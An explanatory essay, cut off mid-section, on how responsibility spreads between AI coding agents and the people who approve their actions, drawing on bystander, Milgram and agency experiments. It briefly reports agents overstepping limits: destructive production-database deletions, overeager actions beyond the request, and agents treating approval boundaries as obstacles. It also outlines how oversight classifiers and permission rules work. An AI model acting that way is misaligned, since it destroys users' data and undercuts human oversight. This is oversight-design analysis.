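# Diffusion of responsibility between AI agents and the humans who approve their actions

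## What is an approval prompt, and what would it mean for responsibility to diffuse?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or fill in web forms, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Many agents stop before some of these steps and ask a person to allow or refuse the next one. This request is an approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the approver. Diffusion of responsibility is an older idea from social psychology that when several people share an act or could prevent a harm, each of them feels or acts less responsible for it. An approved action has at least two contributors, the agent that proposed it and the person who allowed it. This raises the question of whether the approver still treats the decision as their own, and whether other people should treat it as the approver's.

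Such prompts are common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running.

### The deleted orders

Suppose an engineer at a company that sells medical supplies by post asks an agent to tidy the test database, a practice copy with made-up customers. The agent finds a database address in a settings file, assumes it is the test copy, and proposes a command that deletes every order with no recent activity. The address belongs to the production database, which holds real customers' orders. The approval prompt shows the description "Remove stale test orders" with the command underneath, and the engineer clicks "approve". The command deletes one customer's standing order for insulin needles, so the next delivery doesn't arrive.

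This scenario is realistic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes an internal log of agent misbehaviour that includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) against a production database. Anthropic separates overeager agents, which understand the goal but go further than the user would want, from honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test one. The deleted orders are an honest mistake. Both kinds count as overreach, meaning an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for. In July 2025 the company Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during development work, so somebody had made the decisive error before the agent proposed anything.

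Five parties matter in the invented case. The engineer is both the user, who set the task, and the approver, who answered the prompt. The developer built the agent, the deployer (the medical supply company) put it to use, and the person harmed is the customer, who never saw a prompt and has probably never heard of the agent. Another company might have sent the prompt to a database administrator, but the user and the approver are usually the same person. An engineer who has to finish a task and also police it has two conflicting jobs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight should be a joint effort and that the burden now falls almost entirely on users. They want developers to build interfaces that help overseers keep track of what is happening, and deployers to train overseers, rotate them and watch for fatigue.

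### From proposal to log

The model cannot touch the database directly. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its input, in this case the line of text to run. Ordinary software around the model receives the call and determines what happens to it. According to Anthropic, the check in Claude Code, its coding agent, starts with hooks, which are scripts that can refuse a call or pass it on. The software then applies the rules in the settings. Deny rules block the call, ask rules force a prompt, and allow rules let the call through. The software tries them in that order, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. Anthropic states explicitly that the software, not the model, enforces these rules. Telling the agent in plain words to stay away from production affects what it attempts but does not create a rule.

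Many tool calls never reach a person. Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands, such as listing the contents of a folder, that it normally runs without asking for approval. The approver therefore sees only some of what the agent does, and someone else set most of the criteria that decide which actions those are.

When a shell command needs approval, the prompt shows a short description, the command itself and a list of answers. The person can say no, say yes, or say yes and ask not to see commands of that form again. In many cases, they can also say yes and switch to automatic review. The "don't ask again" answer approves the command and saves a rule that covers later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. A "no" normally stops the agent, but if the person types a reason, it goes back to the model and the agent continues working. After a yes, the software runs the command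 and returns the output to the model, which then proposes its next call.

Finally, the decision is logged. Anthropic says each entry records the time, the tool, the word "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision, which can be a setting, a hook, or a user's temporary or permanent answer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also record whether configuration or the user decided, but this logging is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For the deleted orders, the entry would be an "accept" from a user, whether the engineer had checked the address against the company's list of servers or had clicked without looking.

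### Four places to put the decision

The engineer in the example worked under per-action approval, in which the person decides on each action separately. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, still starts this way. Under its default level, "Manual permissions", any action the user's settings do not already clear waits for confirmation, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The advantage of this design is that the fatal command appears on a person's screen before it runs. The drawback is the number of prompts. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so many times that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

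With plan approval, the person decides only once, on a described series of steps. Google's coding agent Jules writes a plan in ordinary language before it writes any code, and the user can open each step, ask for changes and then click to approve. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* notes that if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan. In January 2026 Google added a second agent to criticise plans that go ahead without human intervention. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) credits it with a 9.5% reduction in task failures, which measures whether the work got done and gives little information about harm. Plan approval would not have helped much with the deleted orders. Any sensible reader would approve the step "Delete stale orders from the test database", and the agent picks the wrong address only after that approval,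 when the person has no further decision to make.

A person can decide even earlier by setting a standing rule, which allows a whole class of actions, refuses them, or sends them to the person for approval. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, accepts such rules at start-up. One example in GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* allows every command of the version-control program git except the one that publishes changes to a shared copy. Users can also create rules when they answer prompts, because some of the options save their consent for the current project. Suppose the engineer had allowed all use of the database program last month in order to run a harmless query. The deletion would then run without a prompt. The engineer would have consented to the whole category, but nobody would have considered this deletion.

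In automated review, a second model or classifier allows or blocks each action in place of a person. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic has made it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code, where earlier versions started by asking the user. The classifier blocks actions that escalate beyond the user's request. Its default block list includes production deployments, migrations, and the deletion of lasting resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name. It has a decent chance of stopping the engineer's command. But when Claude Code itself sends a request to the classifier, it removes the results of the agent's tool use so that hostile text in a file cannot manipulate the decision. This would also remove the settings file with the misleading address. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the prompts return and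 a person decides again.

OpenAI, which offers a similar option in Codex, argues for using a separate reviewer instead of just telling the agent to be careful. It reasons that the main agent is optimised to complete the task, which pushes it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer's only task is to assess requests to cross that boundary. By default, Codex still sends approval requests to the user.

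Products mix these designs. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser agent with a manual mode, an automatic mode and a mode with no checks. In manual mode in the older version of its side panel, the user approves a plan that lists the websites the agent may use, then gets further prompts before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. In the newer version, the user approves each action in manual mode, and automatic review is the default. The field is also changing quickly. Wang and colleagues found that none of their 21 products relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. Yet they discussed Claude Code, whose auto mode does something very close to that. Either their category was narrow or their April count is out of date.

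For responsibility, the important difference among these designs is how far removed the human decision is from the act. A person may have made that decision a second, an hour or a month before the command runs. Under automated review, a person may never have made a decision about that command, only an earlier choice (or an unchanged default) to let a classifier decide.

### Four questions inside one word

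Asking who is responsible for the customer's missing needles can mean several things. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1968 distinguished responsibility as a role, as a cause, as a capacity and as liability. A slightly different division is more useful for approval prompts, because psychologists, the public and courts are answering different questions.

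One question about responsibility is what caused the loss. The agent wrote the command, and the engineer's click was necessary for it to run. So was the company's decision to leave a production address, with working credentials, where an agent doing test work could find it. The developer's choice to show a bare address without warning that it was live was perhaps necessary too. If any one of these had been missing, the order would have survived. All four can be causes, because causation is not a fixed total to be divided among them.

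Felt responsibility is how far a person regards an outcome as their own doing. The engineer might feel guilty about the deletion, or might blame the agent for getting the address wrong. Whoever left the credentials exposed may feel nothing because nobody has told them what happened. Psychologists also study something more basic, the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing and controlling an event through one's own action. A person can later accept that the deletion was their doing even if they had very little sense of agency when they clicked to approve it.

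Attributed responsibility is how far other people blame or credit a person or system. Colleagues who see a user's "accept" in the log may look no further. The customer, who doesn't know about the log, will blame the company. A journalist might blame the AI developer. They can reach these different judgments about the same event without knowing how responsible the engineer feels.

Legal liability is a duty in law to pay, repair or be punished. It need not follow blame. The company might have to compensate the customer even if everyone there agrees that the engineer was careless, or that nobody was.

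The four answers can therefore all differ. The agent chose the wrong target, the engineer feels little responsibility, colleagues blame the engineer, and the company pays. None of these answers settles whether the engineer deserves the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "culpability" to mean blameworthiness based on intention, knowledge or control. The engineer clearly did not intend the harm, but it is much harder to say how much they knew or could have found out from that prompt.

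### Diffusion and its neighbours

Four terms describe what can go wrong here, and writers on AI often blur them.

Responsibility diffuses when each party feels or acts less responsible because others share the act or could prevent the harm. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, found that people who believed others could also hear an emergency felt less personal responsibility and were slower to report it. Similarly, the engineer might feel less responsible after assuming that the agent had checked the address and that the company would have locked anything dangerous.

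Displacement means treating someone else, usually whoever gave the order, as the one responsible. An engineer might displace responsibility by saying that management told everyone to use the agent and keep up the pace. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, describes displacement and diffusion as two of the ways people switch off the self-reproach that normally restrains them. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement*, a teaching resource, illustrates displacement with a firm that says regulations forced it to hide its violations, and diffusion with the excuse "It wasn't my idea… We all said OK". The psychologist Stanley Milgram used the term "agentic state", which is unrelated to AI agents, for seeing oneself as the instrument of another's will. Approval reverses the usual roles, because the human approver formally gives permission and the machine carries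 out the action.

A responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly be held responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that if people can no longer predict or control what a learning machine does, the usual grounds for holding them responsible no longer apply. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that learning machines did not create the problem, since bureaucracies and companies have long produced harms in which every individual has a decent excuse, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. There would be a responsibility gap for the deleted orders if the engineer could not have recognised the address, the company had followed accepted practice in setting up access, and the developer could not have foreseen the error. In many real incidents, at least one of these conditions will not hold.

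A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), whose main cases are a nuclear accident and an airliner crash. It is named after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that here the human protects the reputation of the machine. The engineer is a moral crumple zone if the prompt gave them no practical way to tell test from production and the company's report still lists "human error" as the cause.

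Diffusion and displacement describe how people feel and behave. The terms "gap" and "crumple zone" are judgments about whether blame falls where it should: in a gap, nobody can fairly be blamed, and in a crumple zone, the person closest to the action gets too much of the blame. Because feeling responsible and being blamed are separate, an approver may feel less responsible because an agent did the work, check less carefully as a result, and then take more of the blame because their name is on the approval.

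### Does approval prevent harm, or only move the blame?

One view is that approval prevents harm. The engineer knows, or can find out, things that the agent has got wrong, such as which database belongs to real customers, and can refuse with one click. Wang and colleagues lean towards this view. They argue that only the human can supply the intention by which an agent's action is judged right or wrong, though they also think that current prompts serve this purpose badly. The rival view is that approval only moves the blame. On this view, harmful commands go through about as often as they would without approval, but a log now records that somebody approved them. Mitchell and colleagues supply much of the material for this suspicion, although they conclude that developers and deployers should support the overseer properly.

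If approval prevents harm, people should refuse the deletion far more often than the harmless commands around it. If approval only moves the blame, they should refuse both at about the same rate, and observers should hold the engineer more responsible than they would have without the prompt. An overall approval rate can't show which claim is right, even one as high as the 93% that Anthropic reports for manual prompts in Claude Code, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and should be approved. Both claims could also be partly true, since a prompt might stop half of all such deletions and still leave the approver blamed for the other half.

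## What do the bystander and obedience experiments show about sharing a harmful act?

In the bystander experiments, people fail to stop a harm that others could also have stopped, while in the obedience experiments, people help to inflict a harm because someone tells them to. Approving an agent's action partly resembles both. The engineer who approved the command that deleted the orders failed to stop it and also set it running.

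### A seizure over the intercom

Darley and Latané put students at New York University into separate rooms to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not confer, and the experimenter had promised not to listen in. Every voice except the participant's own was a recording. In one, a young man admitted he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer and choke, and said he was going to die. The researchers timed how long the participant took to leave the room and fetch someone.

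Among participants who thought they alone could hear him, 85% raised the alarm before his microphone cut out. The figure fell to 62% for those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% for those who thought four others were. The average delay rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. The groups were small, with only 13 people in the first and last.

Darley and Latané reasoned that a lone listener bears all of the duty to help and any later blame, while five listeners share them. Since nobody could tell what the others were doing, each could also suppose that help was already on its way. They inferred that people felt less responsible in larger groups from how long participants took to respond. When asked directly, participants in the larger groups said they had known that others were listening but that this had not affected what they did. If they were wrong about that, an approver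 who says that the agent's involvement made no difference could be wrong too.

The people who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these people were still deciding whether to help.

The victim's chance of getting help is nearly the same with five listeners as with one. If each of five listeners has a 31% chance of reporting the seizure before the microphone cuts out, and each acts independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵, or 84%. With a lone listener, the chance is 85%. During the first minute, when speed matters most, the victim is less likely to get help with five listeners. An approval prompt usually goes to only one person, so if that person feels less of a duty to check, nobody else makes up for it.

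### Where the effect weakens

Later work supports the basic finding but suggests that the effect is smaller and more conditional. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when the perpetrator was still there, and when the other bystanders were ordinary participants rather than actors playing passive or people who were only virtually present.

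In one of Fischer's own experiments, the presence of another person reduced helping much less when the attacker looked more dangerous. According to The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and that the resulting arousal pushes them to act.

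Street camera footage shows a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues (2022), in *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?*, analysed 80 filmed conflicts and found bystanders 19 times more likely to intervene when there was danger. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help the victim in 90.9% of cases, and each extra bystander raised the odds of this by about a tenth.

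That is good news for victims, but it does not contradict Darley and Latané. Philpot and colleagues say they measured whether anyone helped, not whether each person became less likely to help when others were present. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four of them intervened.

Approval prompts lack the obvious danger of a street fight. A prompt that reads "Remove stale test orders" gives no sign that a customer depends on one of those orders. Experiments with machine partners test more directly whether people treat an agent as another party who might have prevented the harm. If they do, it would be a mistake to count on alarm to overcome diffusion of responsibility when people review such prompts.

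### From 1 in 40 to 37 in 40

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) reported the first of his experiments at Yale. He recruited 40 men for what he called a study of memory and gave each the role of "teacher". The teacher was told to test a "learner" in the next room and give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, each time using the next switch up on a panel of 30 that ran from 15 to 450 volts. Without the teacher's knowledge, the learner was Milgram's accomplice and the shocks were fake. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and fell silent after 315. If the teacher balked, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Of the 40 men, 26 went up to 450 volts. Psychology students who read a description of the set-up had expected about 1% to do so.

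Milgram ran 23 versions in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, covering 740 people, and left out two in which going on meant disobeying the experimenter. Overall, 43.6% of participants reached 450 volts, but the rate varied enormously with the arrangement. These are the versions that bear most on approval:

| Version | The participant's part | Went to 450 volts |
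|---|---|---|
| Voice feedback (the baseline) | Gave the shocks as ordered and heard the learner cry out next door | 25 of 40 |
| Non-trigger position | Read out the words while another "teacher" gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Touch | Held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Teacher in charge | Worked with a fellow "teacher" whom the experimenter had put in charge of shock levels | 11 of 20 |
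| Peer authority | Heard a fellow "teacher" suggest levels but was free to choose | 4 of 20 |
| Group choice | Bid with two others who kept going higher; the lowest bid set the shock | 7 of 40 |
| Carte blanche | Chose the level alone | 1 of 40 |

Milgram argued in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority* that people who accept a place in someone else's chain of command enter an "agentic state". They feel responsible *to* the authority for doing the job properly and stop feeling responsible *for* what the job does. This explains the two extremes fairly well. Participants with no orders had nobody to hand responsibility to, and 39 out of 40 stopped short of the maximum. Nearly everyone kept going when they only had to read out words, since they had a minor part in someone else's project.

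Kilham and Mann tested the second of these ideas in 1974 by splitting the teacher's role in Milgram's experiment into two jobs. One person passed on the order to shock and another carried it out. The people who passed on the order obeyed more often than those who had to press the switch.

The agentic state explains less well why obedience depended on how close the learner was to the teacher. The experimenter gave the same orders whether the learner was next door, in the same room or in physical contact with the teacher, yet the number of teachers who continued to the highest shock fell from 25 to 16 to 12 out of 40. When the learner was a friend or relative, only 3 of 20 did. Haslam and colleagues found that features related to the experimenter and features related to the learner predicted obedience about equally well, so a theory that deals only with authority leaves out roughly half of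 what mattered.

### How much weight can Milgram's results bear?

Each version had 20 or 40 participants. Milgram did not design the versions as a systematic set, and he often changed more than one thing at a time. The large effect that Haslam and colleagues report for indirectness rests entirely on the non-trigger version, so it includes the influence of anything else unusual about that version. For example, the participant also watched a peer obey without protest. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because when two peers urged the participant to continue, 29 of 40 did so, well short of the 37 in the non-trigger version. But there is no second non-trigger version to check this against.

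A more basic doubt is whether participants believed the shocks were real. Milgram was confident that they did. They rated the last few shocks 13.42 on average, on a scale where 14 meant "extremely painful", and he described men who sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Drawing on later work in the archives, Haslam and colleagues reply that many participants seem to have been sceptical and that Milgram described some versions in his notes as hard to take seriously. Someone who suspects that the learner is acting has little reason to stop, so scepticism could inflate the obedience rates, and it could also distort comparisons between versions if it was greater in some than in others. The recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his four phrases, so the obedience rates partly measure how hard he pushed.

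The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*) reject Milgram's explanation of why people kept giving shocks. They argue that participants cooperated willingly because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific purpose. With a colleague, they asked social psychologists and students to judge how strongly a participant would identify with the experimenter and with the learner in 15 versions of the experiment, and these judgments correlated with the obedience rates. This evidence is suggestive, but some of the social psychologists they asked may have remembered Milgram's results. Milgram's own 1963 list of possible causes includes the study's apparently worthy purpose, and the experimenter appealed to it directly in one of his four phrases, "The experiment requires that you continue."

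Milgram's explanation, that people give up responsibility when someone commands them, doesn't fit the engineer, because nobody commands the engineer to click "approve". Reicher and Haslam's explanation fits better. They argue that people do harm to serve a goal they share, and the engineer chose the agent's goal of tidying the database.

### Who feels responsible when one person gives the order?

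Milgram counted what people did, while Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, used real shocks and measured how responsible people felt. Participants worked in groups of three, taking turns as commander, victim and the person at the keyboard, called the executor here to avoid confusion with AI agents. In one condition, the executor chose freely, 60 times, whether to give the victim a painful shock in return for five euro cents. In another, the commander made each choice and the executor had to carry it out.

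Executors rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when they followed orders. Commanders rated theirs at 81.5%. Taken at face value, these ratings are reassuring, because responsibility seems to shift to the person who made the decision.

But people know that a commander ought to feel responsible, and may answer accordingly, so the researchers also measured the sense of agency indirectly. Every keypress produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to perceive the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they act voluntarily than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, moves their hand. Psychologists call this intentional binding. A longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

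Executors' estimates averaged 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 under orders, so their sense of agency seems to have dropped along with their ratings. Commanders' estimates hardly changed, averaging 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they merely watched someone else choose. On this measure, the commander did not gain the sense of agency that the executor lost, and neither had much of it when the commander gave orders.

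Commanders in that experiment spoke their orders, so the result might have reflected the lack of a physical action. In a second experiment, commanders pressed a key instead, and giving binding orders still did not shorten their estimates. The finding is limited because all the participants were women, everyone knew they would play all three roles, and the second experiment's commanders judged longer and more variable delays. A 50-millisecond difference in estimates is also weak evidence about whether someone would decide to check a database address.

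Another condition in the second experiment resembles approval more closely. The executor saw the commander's instruction on a screen but could ignore it, and executors went against it about a third of the time. Because they were free to reject the instruction, they still felt responsible, rating their own responsibility at 83%, compared with 37% when they had to obey. Their time estimates were also shorter. Commanders whose instructions could be ignored rated their own responsibility at only 42%.

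### Commanders, messengers and a robot

Unlike those executors, an approver leaves the action to somebody or something else. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) studied people in that position in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*. Participants sent a shock or no-shock order to a third party that always complied. Sometimes they chose the order themselves and sometimes they relayed one from the experimenter. When they chose, the third party was either a person or a simple mechanical device that pressed the button.

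In a first study of 38 people, participants rated their responsibility at 82% when commanding the robot, 81% when commanding a person and 56% when relaying an order. In a second study of 48 people, the figures were 86%, 76% and 56%. Felt responsibility clearly depended more on making the decision than on who carried it out. Participants felt more responsible commanding the robot than a person in the second study, but there was no clear difference in the first. They ordered about 24 of 60 shocks in the first study and about 22 in the second, with little difference between the person and the robot.

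This robot had no part in the decision. It could not propose a shock, misjudge a situation or describe a dangerous action as routine. It is more like the software that runs an approved command than the model that wrote the command.

Time estimates did not differ between the three roles. The study had no condition in which participants pressed the shock button themselves, so Caspar and colleagues could not tell whether the sense of agency was equally low or equally high in all three. They compared the participants' brain scans with scans from an earlier experiment in which people had pressed the button. A pattern of activity associated with seeing others in pain was stronger in people who chose freely and pressed the button than in people who relayed orders. The same comparison with commanders was inconclusive.

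In the second study, commanders who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks, and so did commanders with shorter time estimates. The correlations were moderate (about 0.4 in size) and do not establish the direction of cause and effect. People who had already decided to be kind may have been more willing to claim the decision as theirs. Still, this is some of the only evidence here that felt responsibility goes with less harm, which most worries about diffusion assume.

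Habit may also play a part. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) found that following orders lengthened civilians' time estimates, as before. Junior officer cadets and privates gave relatively long estimates even when they were free to choose. Senior cadets did not, and the researchers suggest that officer training, with its emphasis on personal accountability, may be the reason. The study compared different groups at one time instead of following the same people through training, so this explanation remains a guess. It would be worth testing on approvers, some of whom answer prompts all day and have never had to justify an answer.

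### Is approving like obeying?

The comparison depends on several separate similarities, and they do not all hold.

Authority is the weakest parallel between these experiments and human approval of an AI agent's actions. Milgram's participants had an experimenter telling them to continue, whereas an approver gets a request from a machine and can refuse it. Haslam and colleagues found that direction to increase the shocks had the strongest effect of all the features they examined. In versions where somebody gave the participant that direction, 49% went to the maximum, compared with 12% in versions where nobody did. Milgram's famous finding that about two in three participants went to the maximum is therefore a poor guide to what approvers will do.

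"Group choice" is a better one. Two other "teachers" proposed a stronger shock each time, but the lowest bid counted, so the participant could veto any increase, as an approver can. Seven of 40 participants let the shocks rise to the maximum. In "peer authority", where a fellow "teacher" suggested the levels and the participant decided, 4 of 20 did. Across both versions, that is 11 of 60 (18%), compared with 1 of 40 when participants chose alone. The groups were small and the versions differed in other ways, but proposals seem to influence people somewhat even when they come from someone with no authority.

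An employer could give the agent authority. In the "teacher in charge" condition, 11 of 20 participants went to the maximum shock under a fellow "teacher" whose only qualification was that the experimenter had assigned them the job. Similarly, if a company tells its engineers to trust the agent and keep the work moving, refusing may begin to feel like defying the company.

Indirectness carries over, since the approver never runs the command, but it is unclear how much harm it adds. The rise to 37 of 40 happened under orders, and Milgram never tried a version in which participants chose freely while someone else pressed the switch. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard did, with mixed results. In their first experiment, people gave slightly more shocks as commanders than as free executors (about 32 out of 60 against 29). In the second, they gave fewer (31 against 36). Unlike in the first experiment,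 the victim in the second could not tell whether the commander or the executor had made the decision. The researchers suspect this caused the reversal, because executors could appear to be following an instruction. If they are right, people are more restrained when a decision can be traced to them, and an approval log that names the approver might help prevent harm.

The idea of a smaller role only partly applies to approvers. Caspar and colleagues describe the non-trigger version as one where another person carried out the participant's decision, which would make it very close to approval, but Haslam and colleagues say the participant only read out words and decided nothing about the shocks. An approver's contribution may be just as brief, but the command cannot run without it. That puts the approver closer to Caspar's commanders, who said they felt highly responsible while their time estimates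 suggested a weak sense of agency. Approvers may well respond the same way, and a survey that measured only how responsible they felt would miss the weak sense of agency.

The effect of distance from the victim applies most easily to humans approving an AI agent's actions. Milgram's participants were much less willing to continue the shocks when the learner was in the room, and the engineer at the screen is very far from the customer waiting for insulin needles.

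The biggest difference between these experiments and the engineer's case is what the person knew. Milgram's participants used switches marked with the voltage and, in most versions, heard a man cry out in protest. Caspar's participants had felt the shocks themselves. These experiments test whether people will go ahead with a harm they know about. The engineer thought the command would delete some made-up orders, which seemed harmless, so obedience isn't needed to explain the approval.

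The bystander experiment is closer on this point, because its participants had to work out what was happening. Of the 65 who filled in a checklist afterwards, 26 said they had not known exactly what was going on, and 20 had thought it must be some sort of fake. If diffusion affects approvers, it probably does so at this earlier stage, by making them less inclined to check whether the address belongs to the test database. Neither Milgram nor Caspar gave participants anything to check, so we cannot estimate from their results how much less checking to expect.

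## Does a person feel less responsible when the other party is a machine?

Experiments with machine partners have produced two sets of findings that seem to contradict each other but could both be right, because the experiments compare different situations and ask different questions. In some, people report less control over an outcome when a machine could also have acted, and less responsibility when a machine leaves them only one option. In others, when a team of one person and one AI system makes a mistake, people give the person a larger share of the responsibility than they would in a team of two people, even if they imagine being that person.

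### When a machine could also have acted

*Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game built on the logic of the bystander experiments. A balloon inflates on a screen towards a pin. The player can stop it at any time and lose some points. They lose fewer points the longer they wait, but they lose the most if the balloon bursts. In some rounds the player is alone, and in others a small wheeled robot called Cozmo sits across the table and can also stop the balloon. If Cozmo stops it, the player loses nothing. After each round, players rate from 1 to 8 how much control they felt over the number of points lost.

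When the player stopped the balloon, the robot had done nothing, and a light on the screen showed who had acted. Even so, the 30 players rated their control in these rounds lower when the robot was playing (6.23 on average) than when they were alone (6.50). They lost slightly fewer points with the robot there, so disappointment about the score doesn't explain the drop.

A second experiment replaced the robot with an old air pump that sometimes broke down before the balloon burst, sparing the player a loss as the robot could. Ratings were nearly the same with the old pump (5.72) as with a new one (5.82). In a third experiment, each player faced the robot on one day and a human on another, and the feeling of control dropped by a similar amount with both. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less control when they see the other party as something that plans and acts. They suggest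 that keeping another party's possible actions in mind makes it harder to choose one's own, which weakens the feeling of control.

People seem more likely to treat an AI agent like the robot than like the pump, since the agent proposes steps and explains them in sentences. But the evidence that the robot and the pump affect people differently is fairly weak. Different people faced each one, and the two drops (0.27 and 0.10 of a point) are not far apart. How lifelike or intelligent players thought the robot was also had no clear relation to how much control they felt.

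People also feel less in control when the partner is a program on a screen instead of a physical robot. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) reports a similar game played online, with a growing circle in place of the balloon and a smiling emoji called "Bobby" in place of the robot. Bobby was a simple program that followed a fixed script. On a scale from 1 to 100, the 123 people in the first analysis rated their control at 69 when playing alone and 63 when Bobby could also stop the circle. Among the 102 people in the second analysis, the ratings were 72 and 62.

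The second experiment added rounds in which Bobby watched but could not act. In those rounds, players rated their control at 70, about the same as when they were alone. The machine's presence alone made little difference to their sense of control, which depended on whether they believed it might step in. Darley and Latané proposed something similar about people who heard the seizure and thought that others could also fetch help.

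These ratings measure how much control players felt, and a player who reports 62 out of 100 may still accept full responsibility for the points lost. The drops are also small. If approving an agent's action had the same effect, the engineer who approved deleting the orders would have felt only slightly less in control than someone working alone, and that difference is unlikely to explain a careless click.

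### Two measures that moved in opposite directions

Le and colleagues also measured the sense of agency indirectly, using the intentional binding effect, as Caspar and colleagues did. When a player stopped the circle, a tone sounded, and a moment later the circle changed colour. The player then held down a key for as long as that gap had seemed to last. In the first experiment, players reproduced on average 110% of the real gap when they only watched the circle stop, 98% when they stopped it while playing alone, and 91% when they stopped it while Bobby was also playing. Shorter estimates suggest a stronger sense of agency, so players seemed to feel more strongly that they had caused the change when Bobby was playing, even though they reported less control.

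To give the rating, a player looks back at the round, remembers that Bobby could have acted, and consciously decides how much control to claim. The time estimate is supposed to measure how closely the mind links an action to its effect, without the player thinking about who else was involved. Le and colleagues suggest that Bobby strengthened this link by making the action more of a choice. A player who was alone had to press the key or lose the most points, while a player with a partner could have left it to Bobby. On this account, the two results are compatible because someone can feel that they chose to act and also think that it wasn't entirely up to them.

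The result for control ratings is much stronger than the result for time estimates. Across both experiments, the time data were only about three times as likely if Bobby made a difference as if he made none, which is roughly the minimum the researchers count as evidence, while the control ratings were over a thousand times as likely. In the second experiment, the time estimates also did not clearly differ between rounds in which Bobby could act and rounds in which he only watched. Psychologists disagree about whether binding measures agency at all, because people also perceive a cause and its effect as closer together in time when nobody acts intentionally.

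Another reason not to apply the time result to approval is that players in these games stopped the balloon or circle themselves, whereas an approver only gives permission. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) studied something closer to approval. A player pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character on the screen moved that way and won or lost ten points. In some rounds the player chose the direction with an arrow key. In others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked at random.

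Among the 47 people in the analysis, time estimates suggested a sense of agency over the computer's spoken reply but not over the character's movement. Choosing the direction didn't change this result, but it made a large difference to what people said. They mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction, and mostly denied it when they had pressed the space bar. Caspar's commanders similarly accepted responsibility for orders that a robot carried out.

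This experiment had no rounds in which people merely watched, so it lacks the baseline that Le and colleagues had for estimates made when a person has no part in the event. Players who could choose a direction went for the points in 99% of rounds, so the experiment also can't show whether people accept that they caused a bad result when they gave a specific instruction, which was the engineer's situation.

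Approval falls somewhere between pressing the arrow key and pressing the space bar. Someone who reads the deletion command, checks the address and clicks "approve" has chosen a particular result, even though the agent proposed it. Clicking without reading also causes a result, but the person doesn't know what it will be. If the findings of Didion and colleagues carry over, the careful approver would be more willing to say "I did that" than the careless one, even though the careless one has more to answer for.

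### When the only choice is yes or no

Per-action approval usually offers one proposed action and a way to refuse it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Don't blame me*, an experiment on drone oversight. The 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. They had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six actions available, depending on the group. In the last video, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility.

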